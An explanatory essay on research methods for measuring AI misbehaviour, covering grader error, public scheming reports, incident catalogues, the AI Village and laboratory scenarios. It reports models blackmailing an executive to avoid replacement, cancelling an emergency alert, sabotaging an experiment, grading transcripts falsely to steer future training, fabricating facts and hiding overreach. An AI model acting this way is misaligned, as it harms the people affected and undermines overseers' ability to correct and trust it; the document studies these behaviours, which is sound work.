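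The rule assumes the researchers would have recognised every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial before interpreting a count of zero. If a grader catches only a share s of real cases, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). If s is 20%, zero flags in 100,000 conversations are compatible with a rate of up to 15 in 100,000.

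*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that checked AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one set of conversations that contained failures, it flagged none. The correction for grader error cannot recover the true rate from such a result, because a grader that misses most failures can flag none at very different true rates.

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations for users who had adopted a moral judgement from Claude that went against their own values, and found none. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at about 2 in a million. But the team had no confirmed examples to test the grader on, so its sensitivity is unknown. The conversation also wouldn't show the problem if a user regretted the judgement months later, as may happen, or never recognised it as a mistake. The limit therefore applies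 only to cases that are visible in a conversation and that this grader would recognise.

Conversations also need to be independent. If 100,000 conversations come from 1,000 people who each keep asking for the same kind of help, they provide much less evidence than conversations with 100,000 different people.

Drug regulators face a similar problem when doctors and patients report a side effect that never appeared in the trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against estimating the frequency by dividing the number of reports by the number of people taking the drug. It recommends the rule of three, which sets an upper limit on the frequency by dividing three by the number of people in the trials. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because with 300 people the limit is 1% even if the true frequency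 is much lower. Regulators still prefer it to a rate that depends on how many people decided to send in a report.

### Counting public reports

People also report misbehaving AI systems on social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, used posts on X to look for scheming. An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly ignoring a direct instruction.

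The search found 3,391,950 posts from between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI along with either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful posts, then removed the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", but they are posts that might contain evidence of scheming.

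Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 posts scored 5 or more. To reach 5, a post needed a screenshot or transcript in which scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Merging posts about the same event reduced the total to 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

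The 895 posts are about 0.5% of those Opus scored, the same flagged rate as in the table above. If Opus's specificity were 99.7%, about 550 of the 895 would be false positives. The researchers tested Opus on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Its agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is a good result for such a difficult judgement, but it probably makes Opus look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose Opus for doing best of nine models on the same 52 posts. The sample is also far too small to distinguish a specificity of 99.7% from one of 99.5%.

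The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. The researchers use the growth in these posts as a baseline for how much more people were discussing the subject. The rise in incidents is much too large to be random variation, but a statistical test cannot show what caused it.

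It helps to break the count into its parts:

public reports = usage × rate of behaviour × chance of notice × chance of posting

Usage here means the number of tasks people give to AI systems, and the rate is the share of those tasks in which the behaviour occurs. The chance of posting is the chance that someone who notices a case will post it with enough evidence to count. Dividing the larger increase by the smaller (4.9/1.7) removes anything that multiplies both counts equally and leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold. The table shows how this division affects each part.

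| Part of the count | What the 1.7-fold comparison removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Growth that increases incidents and general discussion equally | A shift towards agents that can delete files or change settings |
| Rate of behaviour | Some of any real increase, because people also discuss real incidents | The rest of the increase |
| Chance of notice | A general rise in awareness that leads to more posts of every kind | Better logs that make clear cases easier to spot |
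| Chance of posting | A general rise in people's readiness to post about scheming | A growing habit of including a clear screenshot |

The remaining 2.9-fold rise could have happened without any change in how the models behave. For example, it would result if the use of agents doubled relative to general discussion of scheming, while users became 20% more likely to notice a clear case and 20% more likely to post good evidence of it (2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88). These figures are only illustrative, but several new agent products did come out during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the increase. To estimate how often models misbehave, they would need to know how many interactions gave a model the opportunity to do so, and only the companies have that information.

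The comparison could also make a real increase look smaller. If models started misbehaving more often, people would post more about it, and many of those posts would pass the first filter without good enough evidence to score 5. Dividing by the 1.7-fold rise would then remove part of the increase the researchers wanted to measure.

The total is also hard to interpret. The researchers expect the true number of cases to be much higher, because many people never post about an AI error and some employers forbid it. But screenshots can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood its instructions. The collection is much better for finding kinds of behaviour that deserve an experiment than for counting cases. It also contains many incidents missing from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories.

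Other catalogues depend more on what companies choose to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

Only some of these cases are field data. METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do, choosing those that seemed the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes that most of these occurred in real use. The companies in the assessment shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests that aim to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the cases more informative about ordinary work, but they are still not a random sample.

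Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave more often, because a company that describes its incidents in detail will contribute more cases. A company that published nothing would not appear at all.

METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Both scales have four tiers, which reflect how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. By this measure, 25 of the 44 cases (57%) involve both overreach and deception. This doesn't mean that 57% of misbehaving agents are deceptive, because METR selected cases partly for interest, and deception makes a case more interesting.

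In the 44 cases in the catalogue, no agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up in a catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### Between field and laboratory

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents work on open-ended goals for weeks at a time. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they all share a group chat. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky reports on 19 models that pursued 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and building an audience for a newsletter, between April and December 2025. The organisers choose the models, goals and working hours, as they would in a laboratory. But the agents use real websites and write to real people, and nobody decides in advance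 what the agents will encounter.

Tekofsky describes the results as existence proofs and warns that another run could turn out quite differently. One reason is that the Village has only one copy of each model, with a memory that carries over from day to day. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with a website, it recorded a series of software errors in its memory, and this record led it to attribute its own misclicks to further software errors. A fresh copy of the same model might not have done so.

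The agents also influence one another. When OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Anyone counting false statements about the list would find many that all go back to one mistake.

This makes even a large count from the Village hard to interpret. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about 1 in 1,700 summaries) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did it. That figure excludes false claims that agents made without expressing any such intention, so it is not the overall rate of false claims. The summaries are also not independent observations of how models behave, because they all come from a small group of agents that were talking to each other.

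A model may not believe its situation is real even when it is dealing with real websites and real people. By late 2025 the agents more often assumed that they were in training or a test, and Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation". This weakens one of the main advantages of field data over experiments.

The Village makes it easy to follow up an observation with an experiment. During a contest to play as many games as possible, agents announced which games were going well, and other agents switched to them. The organisers then repeated the contest without letting the agents share this information, and each agent stuck with the game it had started.

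## Laboratory experiments: how the set-up shapes the result

An experiment adds a comparison in which only one thing changes. Language models suit this method unusually well because researchers can give a model the same text hundreds of times, and earlier attempts don't affect later ones. They can then change one sentence and see how often the answer changes.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt given to models acting as graders. Each grader read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance, and had to label them "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers added a sentence saying that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future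 models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls with this version. It was wrong in 16.7% when the sentence applied to the "compliant" label instead, and in 27.8% when there was no such sentence.

The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the sentence must have caused the difference. In the control, which left the sentence out, more than a quarter of the calls still gave the wrong label, usually because the grader treated an ethical refusal as obedience to some higher rule. Without this control, the researchers might have blamed the sentence for all the wrong labels. The result is still narrow, because the team chose transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important, and GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of calls.

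Most experiments on model behaviour use a whole invented scenario, and any detail of it can produce an effect or hide one.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent chooses a harmful action over failing at its goal. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the set-up. Each of sixteen models worked as an email agent at a fictional company, with the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. From the emails, each model learned that the company was abandoning this goal, that it would soon replace the model, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The scenario also discouraged milder responses. For example, each model learned that the decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

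Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Llama 4 did so in 12%, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*. A run counted as blackmail only if Claude Sonnet 3.7 classified it as blackmail and a text search found the right email address and threatening words.

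When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. The only exception was that Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information in one run out of 100. This is good evidence that the threats caused the behaviour in this scenario. It does not show that a threatened agent would usually resort to blackmail elsewhere, because the threats may have had this effect only when the alternatives were blocked. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced a choice between failure and harm. They also suggested that putting the important facts so close together may have encouraged the models to use all of them.

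A different scenario can reverse the order of the models. In another test, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it 94% of the time and Claude Opus 4 65% of the time, although Opus had blackmailed more often.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a fictional cancer research project much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might.

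Anthropic also asked models to consider, before acting, whether they were in a test. The models misbehaved more when they said the situation was real than when they suspected a test. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often models would misbehave in real use. But the researchers did not assign runs to these two groups. Some feature of a run might have made the model more likely both to call the situation real and to blackmail, or a model already likely to blackmail might have been less likely to mention a test. A better experiment would vary the evidence that the situation is real.

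Asking a model whether it is being tested can affect whether it treats the situation as a test. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told AI agents to help cover up crimes, and in some runs added a sentence asking whether this was a test. The transcripts showed models treating the added sentence as a sign that they were being tested.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a later replication, reports no harmful behaviour in 48 runs across the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. There were three runs for each of 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method, and three runs without a case are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. Even if all 16 combinations had the same rate, that rate could still be as high as about 6%. Some of the blackmail replies also hit a length limit before the model had finished deliberating.

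Training can also make such a test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to the blackmail test lowered its measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve its results in separate automated audits. So a model can pass a well-known test without becoming much safer in general.

### Removing the threat and the opportunity

The 2025 scenarios gave models both a reason to misbehave and a convenient way to do it. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed each in turn. It has 35 scenarios, one for every combination of seven industries and five threats, such as shutdown or loss of access to data. The agent discovers the threat and the opportunity while doing routine office tasks, without the time pressure of the earlier experiments. Ten models went through each scenario 25 times, and GPT-5 mini graded the results. The table shows the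 percentage of runs with misbehaviour for seven of the models.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
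| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Misbehaviour nearly vanishes when the threat and the opportunity are both absent. Adding the threat to the opportunity raises the rate by 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 5 for Grok 4.20, and lowers it by about 4 for GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues are reluctant to dismiss this drop as noise, because GPT-5.4 nano shows a small drop too. If they had not tested the opportunity without the threat, they might have concluded that the threat was responsible for the misbehaviour.

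Oddly, the grader recorded misbehaviour by Gemini 3.1 Pro in 34.9% of runs where the researchers had removed the opportunity. The model may have found other ways to misbehave, or the grader may have made mistakes. The grader agreed fairly well with a human expert on 105 replies (0.79, where 1 is perfect), but it often misread neutral phrases as malicious. If it did this more often when a reply discussed a shutdown, threats would raise the measured rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The runs with neither threat nor opportunity cannot rule this out, because they don't show how the grader handles replies to threats.

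Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its own tests, and the model's blackmail rate on those tests fell to almost zero. Anthropic did not train Sonnet 4.6 on such scenarios, yet it does better than Sonnet 4.5 on these new scenarios. This fits the finding that training on a test improves the score more than the behaviour, though Sonnet 4.6 also had other improvements to its training.

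Rankings of models are less reliable when researchers have adjusted a scenario until it produces a failure. In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models did so in none of 200. But the scenario had been refined mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version most likely to make it fail.

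### Wording, graders and sessions

Small changes in wording sometimes have a large effect on results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used language models in place of the human participants in earlier studies. The researchers wrote three versions of a prompt that gave the same information in different words, for example changing "You are participating" to "Imagine you are a person". DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 1.3 percentage points between versions for one study and by 13.3 for another. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which experiments will be sensitive to wording.

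Some experiments use a second model, called an auditor, to play the user and steer the conversation. The auditor's instructions are part of the set-up. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) includes a condition that omits the line telling the auditor that its ultimate goal is to find misalignment. This helps separate what the tested model does in an ordinary conversation from what an auditor looking for misalignment can get it to do.

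A limit on the length of replies can hide an effect. When Lynch and colleagues first tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a grader, it gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls, but many calls ended before it gave any label. Raising the limit from about 10,000 to 32,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) increased the share of calls with a wrong label to 74.4%.

Missing answers can also make a remedy look better than it is. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%. But under that definition the model gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused, and gave the correct label in only about 18%. Refusing is more honest than giving a false label, but counting only the wrong labels would make it look as if the grader now worked.

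Graders cause the most trouble when they make more mistakes in one arm of an experiment (one of the groups being compared) than in another. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy measured how often differently trained versions of Qwen3-32B would let a person die or leak data in agentic misalignment scenarios. They found that an earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had flagged about twice as many killings as it should have, and that the error differed between arms. As with the grader that mistook warmth for flattery, an uneven error can make two versions that behave the same way look different.

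Results can also drift between test sessions. De la Fuente and Conmy found a gap of 0.083 (8.3 percentage points) between two arms, which shrank to 0.002 when they measured both in one session. With their usual 300 runs per scenario, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first one less than 5% of the time, so it would probably have passed an ordinary significance test. The original Qwen model, without any extra training, scored between about 0.40 and 0.46 depending on the session. The researchers now test both arms together when they can, and otherwise retest the original model in each session as a reference point.

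The same paper includes a good example of a negative control, a condition that should show no effect if the researchers' explanation is right. They trained a small model on maths problems with the final answer in a box. On other kinds of questions, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When the training examples also included a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%, apparently because the model had learned the rule. But when the control used a neutral sentence instead, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the figure still rose to 62.5%, which the researchers cannot explain. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 44.5%, so stating the rule seems to help, but it is hard to tell how much.

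### Asking the model about itself

Asking models how they behave would take much less work than building scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this approach with 300 questions about habits such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and their answers were very consistent.

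Self-reports were also a poor guide to behaviour. Across the models, they had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of what the models wrote (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Human ratings and ratings by language models had an average correlation of 0.51, so it was possible to judge the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reports matched human ratings best on verbosity (0.40), but they hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

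Self-reports of "responsiveness" (how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the language-model ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against language-model graders would have thought that it worked. With 25 models, the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is a reason to suspect that models' descriptions of themselves and their ratings of other models share a bias.

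A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. In the AM-Bench runs with both a threat and an opportunity, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved 54.6% of the time, but only 30% of its replies showed that it had noticed both, recognised that exploiting the opportunity would be wrong, and justified its choice. So in at least about a quarter of these runs, it misbehaved without writing out all of that reasoning, and a search for explicit bad intentions could miss those cases.

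### A design that catches these errors

Suppose researchers want to know whether the threat of replacement makes a coding agent more likely to hide a failed test from its user. They give the agent an inbox and a programming task with one test it cannot pass, and ask it to report on its work. In the treatment arm, an email warns that the company will replace the agent if the project falls behind. In the control arm, an email of the same length and tone also creates pressure to finish, but it warns that the company will replace its ticketing software, not the agent, if the project falls behind.

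For the negative control, the researchers repeat both arms with a task in which every test passes. The agent now has no failure to hide, so any report a grader flags is a false positive. The researchers write ten matched pairs of emails and run each email 20 times with each task, for 800 runs in total.

One grader is a simple program that checks whether the report names every failed test in the log. The other is a language model that receives the report and the log but not the emails, which would reveal the arm. The program will wrongly flag an honest report that describes the failure without naming the test. The language model can avoid that mistake, but a defensive tone in the report might skew its grade.

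| Part of the design | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Matched control | Blaming the threat for concealment that deadline pressure or the impossible test would have caused anyway |
| Negative control | A grader that flags honest reports, especially if it does so more often in one arm |
| Ten pairs of emails | An effect that depends on one particular wording |
| Two unrelated graders | A result that comes from one grader's typical mistakes |
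| Repeated runs | Chance differences between one run and the next |
| Random order within one session | Drift between sessions |

Imagine that the language-model grader flags 30% of the treatment runs and 12% of the control runs. When all the tests pass, it still flags 8% of reports with the threat and 1% without it. If it catches every real case and makes false flags equally often on both tasks, the true rates are:

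treatment: (0.30 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 24%

control: (0.12 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 11%

The difference shrinks from 18 points to about 13. If the program finds no difference, the researchers should read the reports on which the two graders disagree before claiming an effect. If neither grader finds a difference, the researchers can add some reports written to hide a failure and check whether the graders notice.

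Running the same email more often cannot replace trying different wordings. With k pairs of emails and n runs of each email, the uncertainty in the average difference is approximately:

(standard error)² = V₁/k + V₂/(k × n)

V₁ is the variance of the threat's effect across wordings, and V₂ is the combined variance from chance in one treatment run and one control run. With the flagged rates above, V₂ is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 0.32. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings, V₁ is 0.01. Ten pairs with 20 runs of each email then give a standard error of about 5 points, while one pair with 200 runs of each gives about 11. Researchers who used only one pair would not see the variation between wordings, so they would report a standard error of about 4 points and think their result was more precise.

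Likewise, AM-Bench's 35 scenarios with 25 runs each reveal more about a model's general behaviour than 875 runs of a single scenario would.

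## Published studies: selection, replication and outdated models

Published studies cover more models and situations than one team could retest, including models that no longer exist. Before comparing a paper with conversation logs or a new experiment, readers need to check exactly what the researchers measured, because titles and abstracts usually simplify it.

### Extracting the claim

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 language models about 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with one that seeks agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). A short summary might be that newer models resist users who want them to agree. The table lists what a reader needs to record to apply the result to a single model.

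| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Haiku 4.5 agrees less often when the user adds "right?" |
| Model and version | Claude Haiku 4.5, through the OpenRouter service, with no system prompt |
| Date | Between July and October 2026 |
| Operationalisation | Share of "yes" answers when the model may reply only yes or no (a refusal counts the same as "no") |
| Baseline | The neutral question, to which the model says yes 24% of the time |
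| Effect size | 19 percentage points less agreement |
| Uncertainty | Statistically significant, but based on 20 choices; on a retest of 91 models, effects changed by 4 points on average |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the neutral question used as the baseline. When that question names both cats, Haiku says yes only 2% of the time, so adding "right?" can lower agreement by at most 2 points. When the question is "Should I go with Luna?", Haiku says yes 59% of the time, and adding "right?" lowers this by 51 points. A reader who recorded only "19 points" might think another study contradicted this one when it had only used a different neutral question.

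When a paper leaves out one of these items, it is safest to narrow the claim. For example, a study of "GPT-4" with no version or date is evidence only about some unspecified version of GPT-4.

### Unnamed versions and small stand-ins

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They could not precisely identify the model in 53 of the papers (73.6%), none of which discussed this as a limitation.

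Evertz and colleagues also tested how much the model version matters. An earlier study of hate speech had identified its model only as GPT-4, so they repeated the work with three versions that OpenAI offered, including GPT-4.1. These detected 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful tweets. In another test, they gave models a secret and tried to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6% of attacks and another in 16.1%.

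The version number may not be enough to identify a model that anyone can download, because people often compress these models to run them on cheaper computers. Llama 3.1 8B revealed the secret in 32.3% of attacks with the strongest compression, 10.0% with the mildest and 21.2% with none.

In 34 of the 72 papers (47.2%), researchers extended their findings to models they had not tested, often larger ones. Small models are cheaper and easier to study, but their results can be a poor guide to larger ones. At most 1% of attacks extracted the secret from GPT-4o, so a warning based on GPT-3.5 Turbo would exaggerate GPT-4o's weakness. Results from small models can also understate a problem, because some problems are worse in larger models.

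All 72 papers concern security and are at least two years old, so the percentages may be different for recent work on model behaviour.

### When nobody can repeat the study

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, separate three questions that people often confuse. A study is replicable if the same data and model give the same results. It is reproducible if the same model gives similar findings on new data, and robust if other models, versions or prompts give similar findings on the same data. (Some fields swap the first two terms.)

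Once a company withdraws a model, researchers can only test a finding's robustness by checking whether it holds in other models. If a newer model gives a different result, the original finding may have been wrong, or the two models may behave differently. A model can be withdrawn within months. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) began testing 60 models in June 2026, and by the time of a follow-up that September, six of them could not be run.

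Even a model that is still available rarely gives identical answers twice. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. The original researchers must run their study several times and report the spread so that later teams have something to compare with. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend downloadable models, because researchers can save the exact version.

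A finding can hold across models and prompts and still be wrong. In one test, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had language models label American legislators' tweets as civil or uncivil, then estimated the difference between the parties. Republicans' tweets appeared to be uncivil less often than Democrats' when humans did the labelling, but more often with all ten combinations of model and prompt. The difference was statistically significant in eight of those ten.

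The models mostly made the same mistakes. When at least one of two models mislabelled a tweet, both did 52% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. A random sample of human-labelled tweets was enough to correct the estimates, though small samples left them imprecise.

### Which results get published

Researchers and journals tend to prefer positive results, which can distort both the number of papers that report an effect and the size they report. Suppose that threatening a model really increases misbehaviour by 5 percentage points, and many teams measure this with a standard error of 5 points. An estimate is statistically significant only if it is above about 9.8 points (1.96 × 5). About 17% of the teams would get such a result, and their estimates would average about 12.5 points. If only those teams published, the average published estimate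 would be two and a half times the true effect. More papers selected in the same way would make this average look more precise without correcting it.

Statistical significance is also an unstable basis for choosing what to publish. When Parikh repeated the "right?" test on 91 models, the results for 22 changed from significant to not significant or the other way. The models' ranking hardly changed (correlation of 0.93), so most of these changes were small shifts around the cut-off.

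As Lin warned, selection can also happen within a single paper if researchers try many prompts and report only the most successful. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend publishing the final prompt in full, the number of runs and a summary of the other prompts.

The wording of a prompt can change results substantially. For *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two people wrote 12 new ways of pressuring a model, and the researchers fixed the wordings before seeing any answers. Three small models gave way less often under the new wordings than under the study's standard script, by an average of 13, 22 and 29 percentage points. Researchers may keep a script because it produces a strong effect, but this comparison can't show whether that happened here.

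The simplest protection against selective reporting is to report every result. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh recorded 17 ways in which models resist or give in to a user, such as offering an alternative or apologising. Six of them differed significantly between companies after a correction for running many tests. The paper gives the results for all 17, so readers can see that the other 11 did not differ significantly.

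### The reanalysis of self-preference

Several papers can also agree because they all lack the same control. Researchers often use a language model as a judge to choose the better of two answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, and four well-known papers reported evidence of it:

- Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied news summaries and linked models' ability to recognise their own writing to their preference for it.
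- *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where researchers can check which answer is right. It also reported that judges were less biased when they reasoned step by step first.
- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) covered helpfulness, truthfulness and translation, with a panel of other language models deciding which answer was better.
- *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), by Mahbub and Feng, reported that replacing just two words with synonyms made judges less likely to recognise their own answers, and less likely to choose them when they were wrong.

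The three papers from 2025 took account of which answer was better, so a judge that simply wrote better answers would not look biased. But a judge that can't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a comparison that the earlier work lacked. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a rival answer, and replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer from another model:

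self-preference = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, because judges can favour whichever comes first. The table gives some examples. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Judge and task | Picks its own losing answer (%) | Picks another model's losing answer (%) | Difference (points) |
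|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 53.9 | 51.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B picks its own wrong answers as often as it picks other models' wrong answers, which is more than a third of the time. It looks biased by the old measure because of how often it picks its own. GPT-4 judged its own poor summaries more harshly than other models' poor summaries.

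Across 37,448 pairs of answers, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The abstract is easy to misread because it links the 89.6% to the results that stayed significant, but the introduction and conclusion make clear that only 10.4% of the effect exceeded the new baseline.

Judges varied widely around that average. On MMLU, seven of 11 judges still showed significant self-preference, and it was strongest in some of the largest models. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favours its own losing answers less than other models'. Capping these at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

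Losing significance also doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. In maths, Qwen2.5 7B still favoured its own wrong answers by 9.4 points, but with only 29 examples the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051).

The new comparison could mislead if the other models' answers were better or worse than the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and the results were similar but less precise. Whether the answers are equally good is harder to check for translations and other open-ended tasks, where language models also decided which answer was worse.

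The reanalysis makes the two proposed remedies look less certain. Step-by-step reasoning helped some judges, but with it Qwen2.5 7B's self-preference in maths rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points. In Mahbub and Feng's set-up, two of the three judges showed no self-preference once the comparison was in place. Changing two words may still make those judges more accurate, but perhaps not by hiding who wrote the answer. Researchers could test this by also changing two words in other models' wrong answers.

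Not using a judge to grade its own company's models is still sensible if the judge favours its own answers, but it doesn't help if the judge cannot identify the right answer.

### Pooling studies

When several studies measure the same effect, researchers can combine them in a meta-analysis. The simplest method assumes that every study estimates one true effect and that results differ only by chance. This is rarely plausible for language models, because the models and prompts differ too. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary:

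result of study i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average effect across all such studies, uᵢ is how far the true effect in study i lies from that average, and eᵢ is chance error. The standard deviation of the uᵢ, written τ, measures how much the true effects vary between studies.

Suppose ten studies find that pressure makes models abandon correct answers more often, by 20 percentage points on average. Each study has a standard error of 5 points, and τ is 15. The standard error of the average is then √((15² + 5²)/10) = 5, and its 95% confidence interval is:

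20 ± 1.96 × 5, or about 10 to 30 points

This interval describes the average. Someone about to test a new model with a new prompt needs a prediction interval, which says where the true effect in that one new setting is likely to lie:

20 ± 2.31 × √(15² + 5²), or about −16 to 56 points

The multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96 because ten studies give only a rough estimate of τ. Pressure clearly has an effect on average, but in a new setting it could have no effect or the opposite one. With 100 such studies, the confidence interval would shrink to about 17 to 23 points, but the prediction interval would still run from about −10 to 50 because the settings would still differ from one another.

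A spread of 15 points is plausible. *Knowledge After Collapse* used the same models and questions and changed only the wording of the pressure, which produced standard deviations of 8 to 13 points. Studies that also use different models and graders could easily vary more.

Pooling results cannot correct for unpublished studies or for a control that every study left out. The studies also need to measure the same thing, which is a particular problem for sycophancy because its definitions conflict. If several studies share a team, grader or set of models, the calculation will treat their results as more independent than they are.

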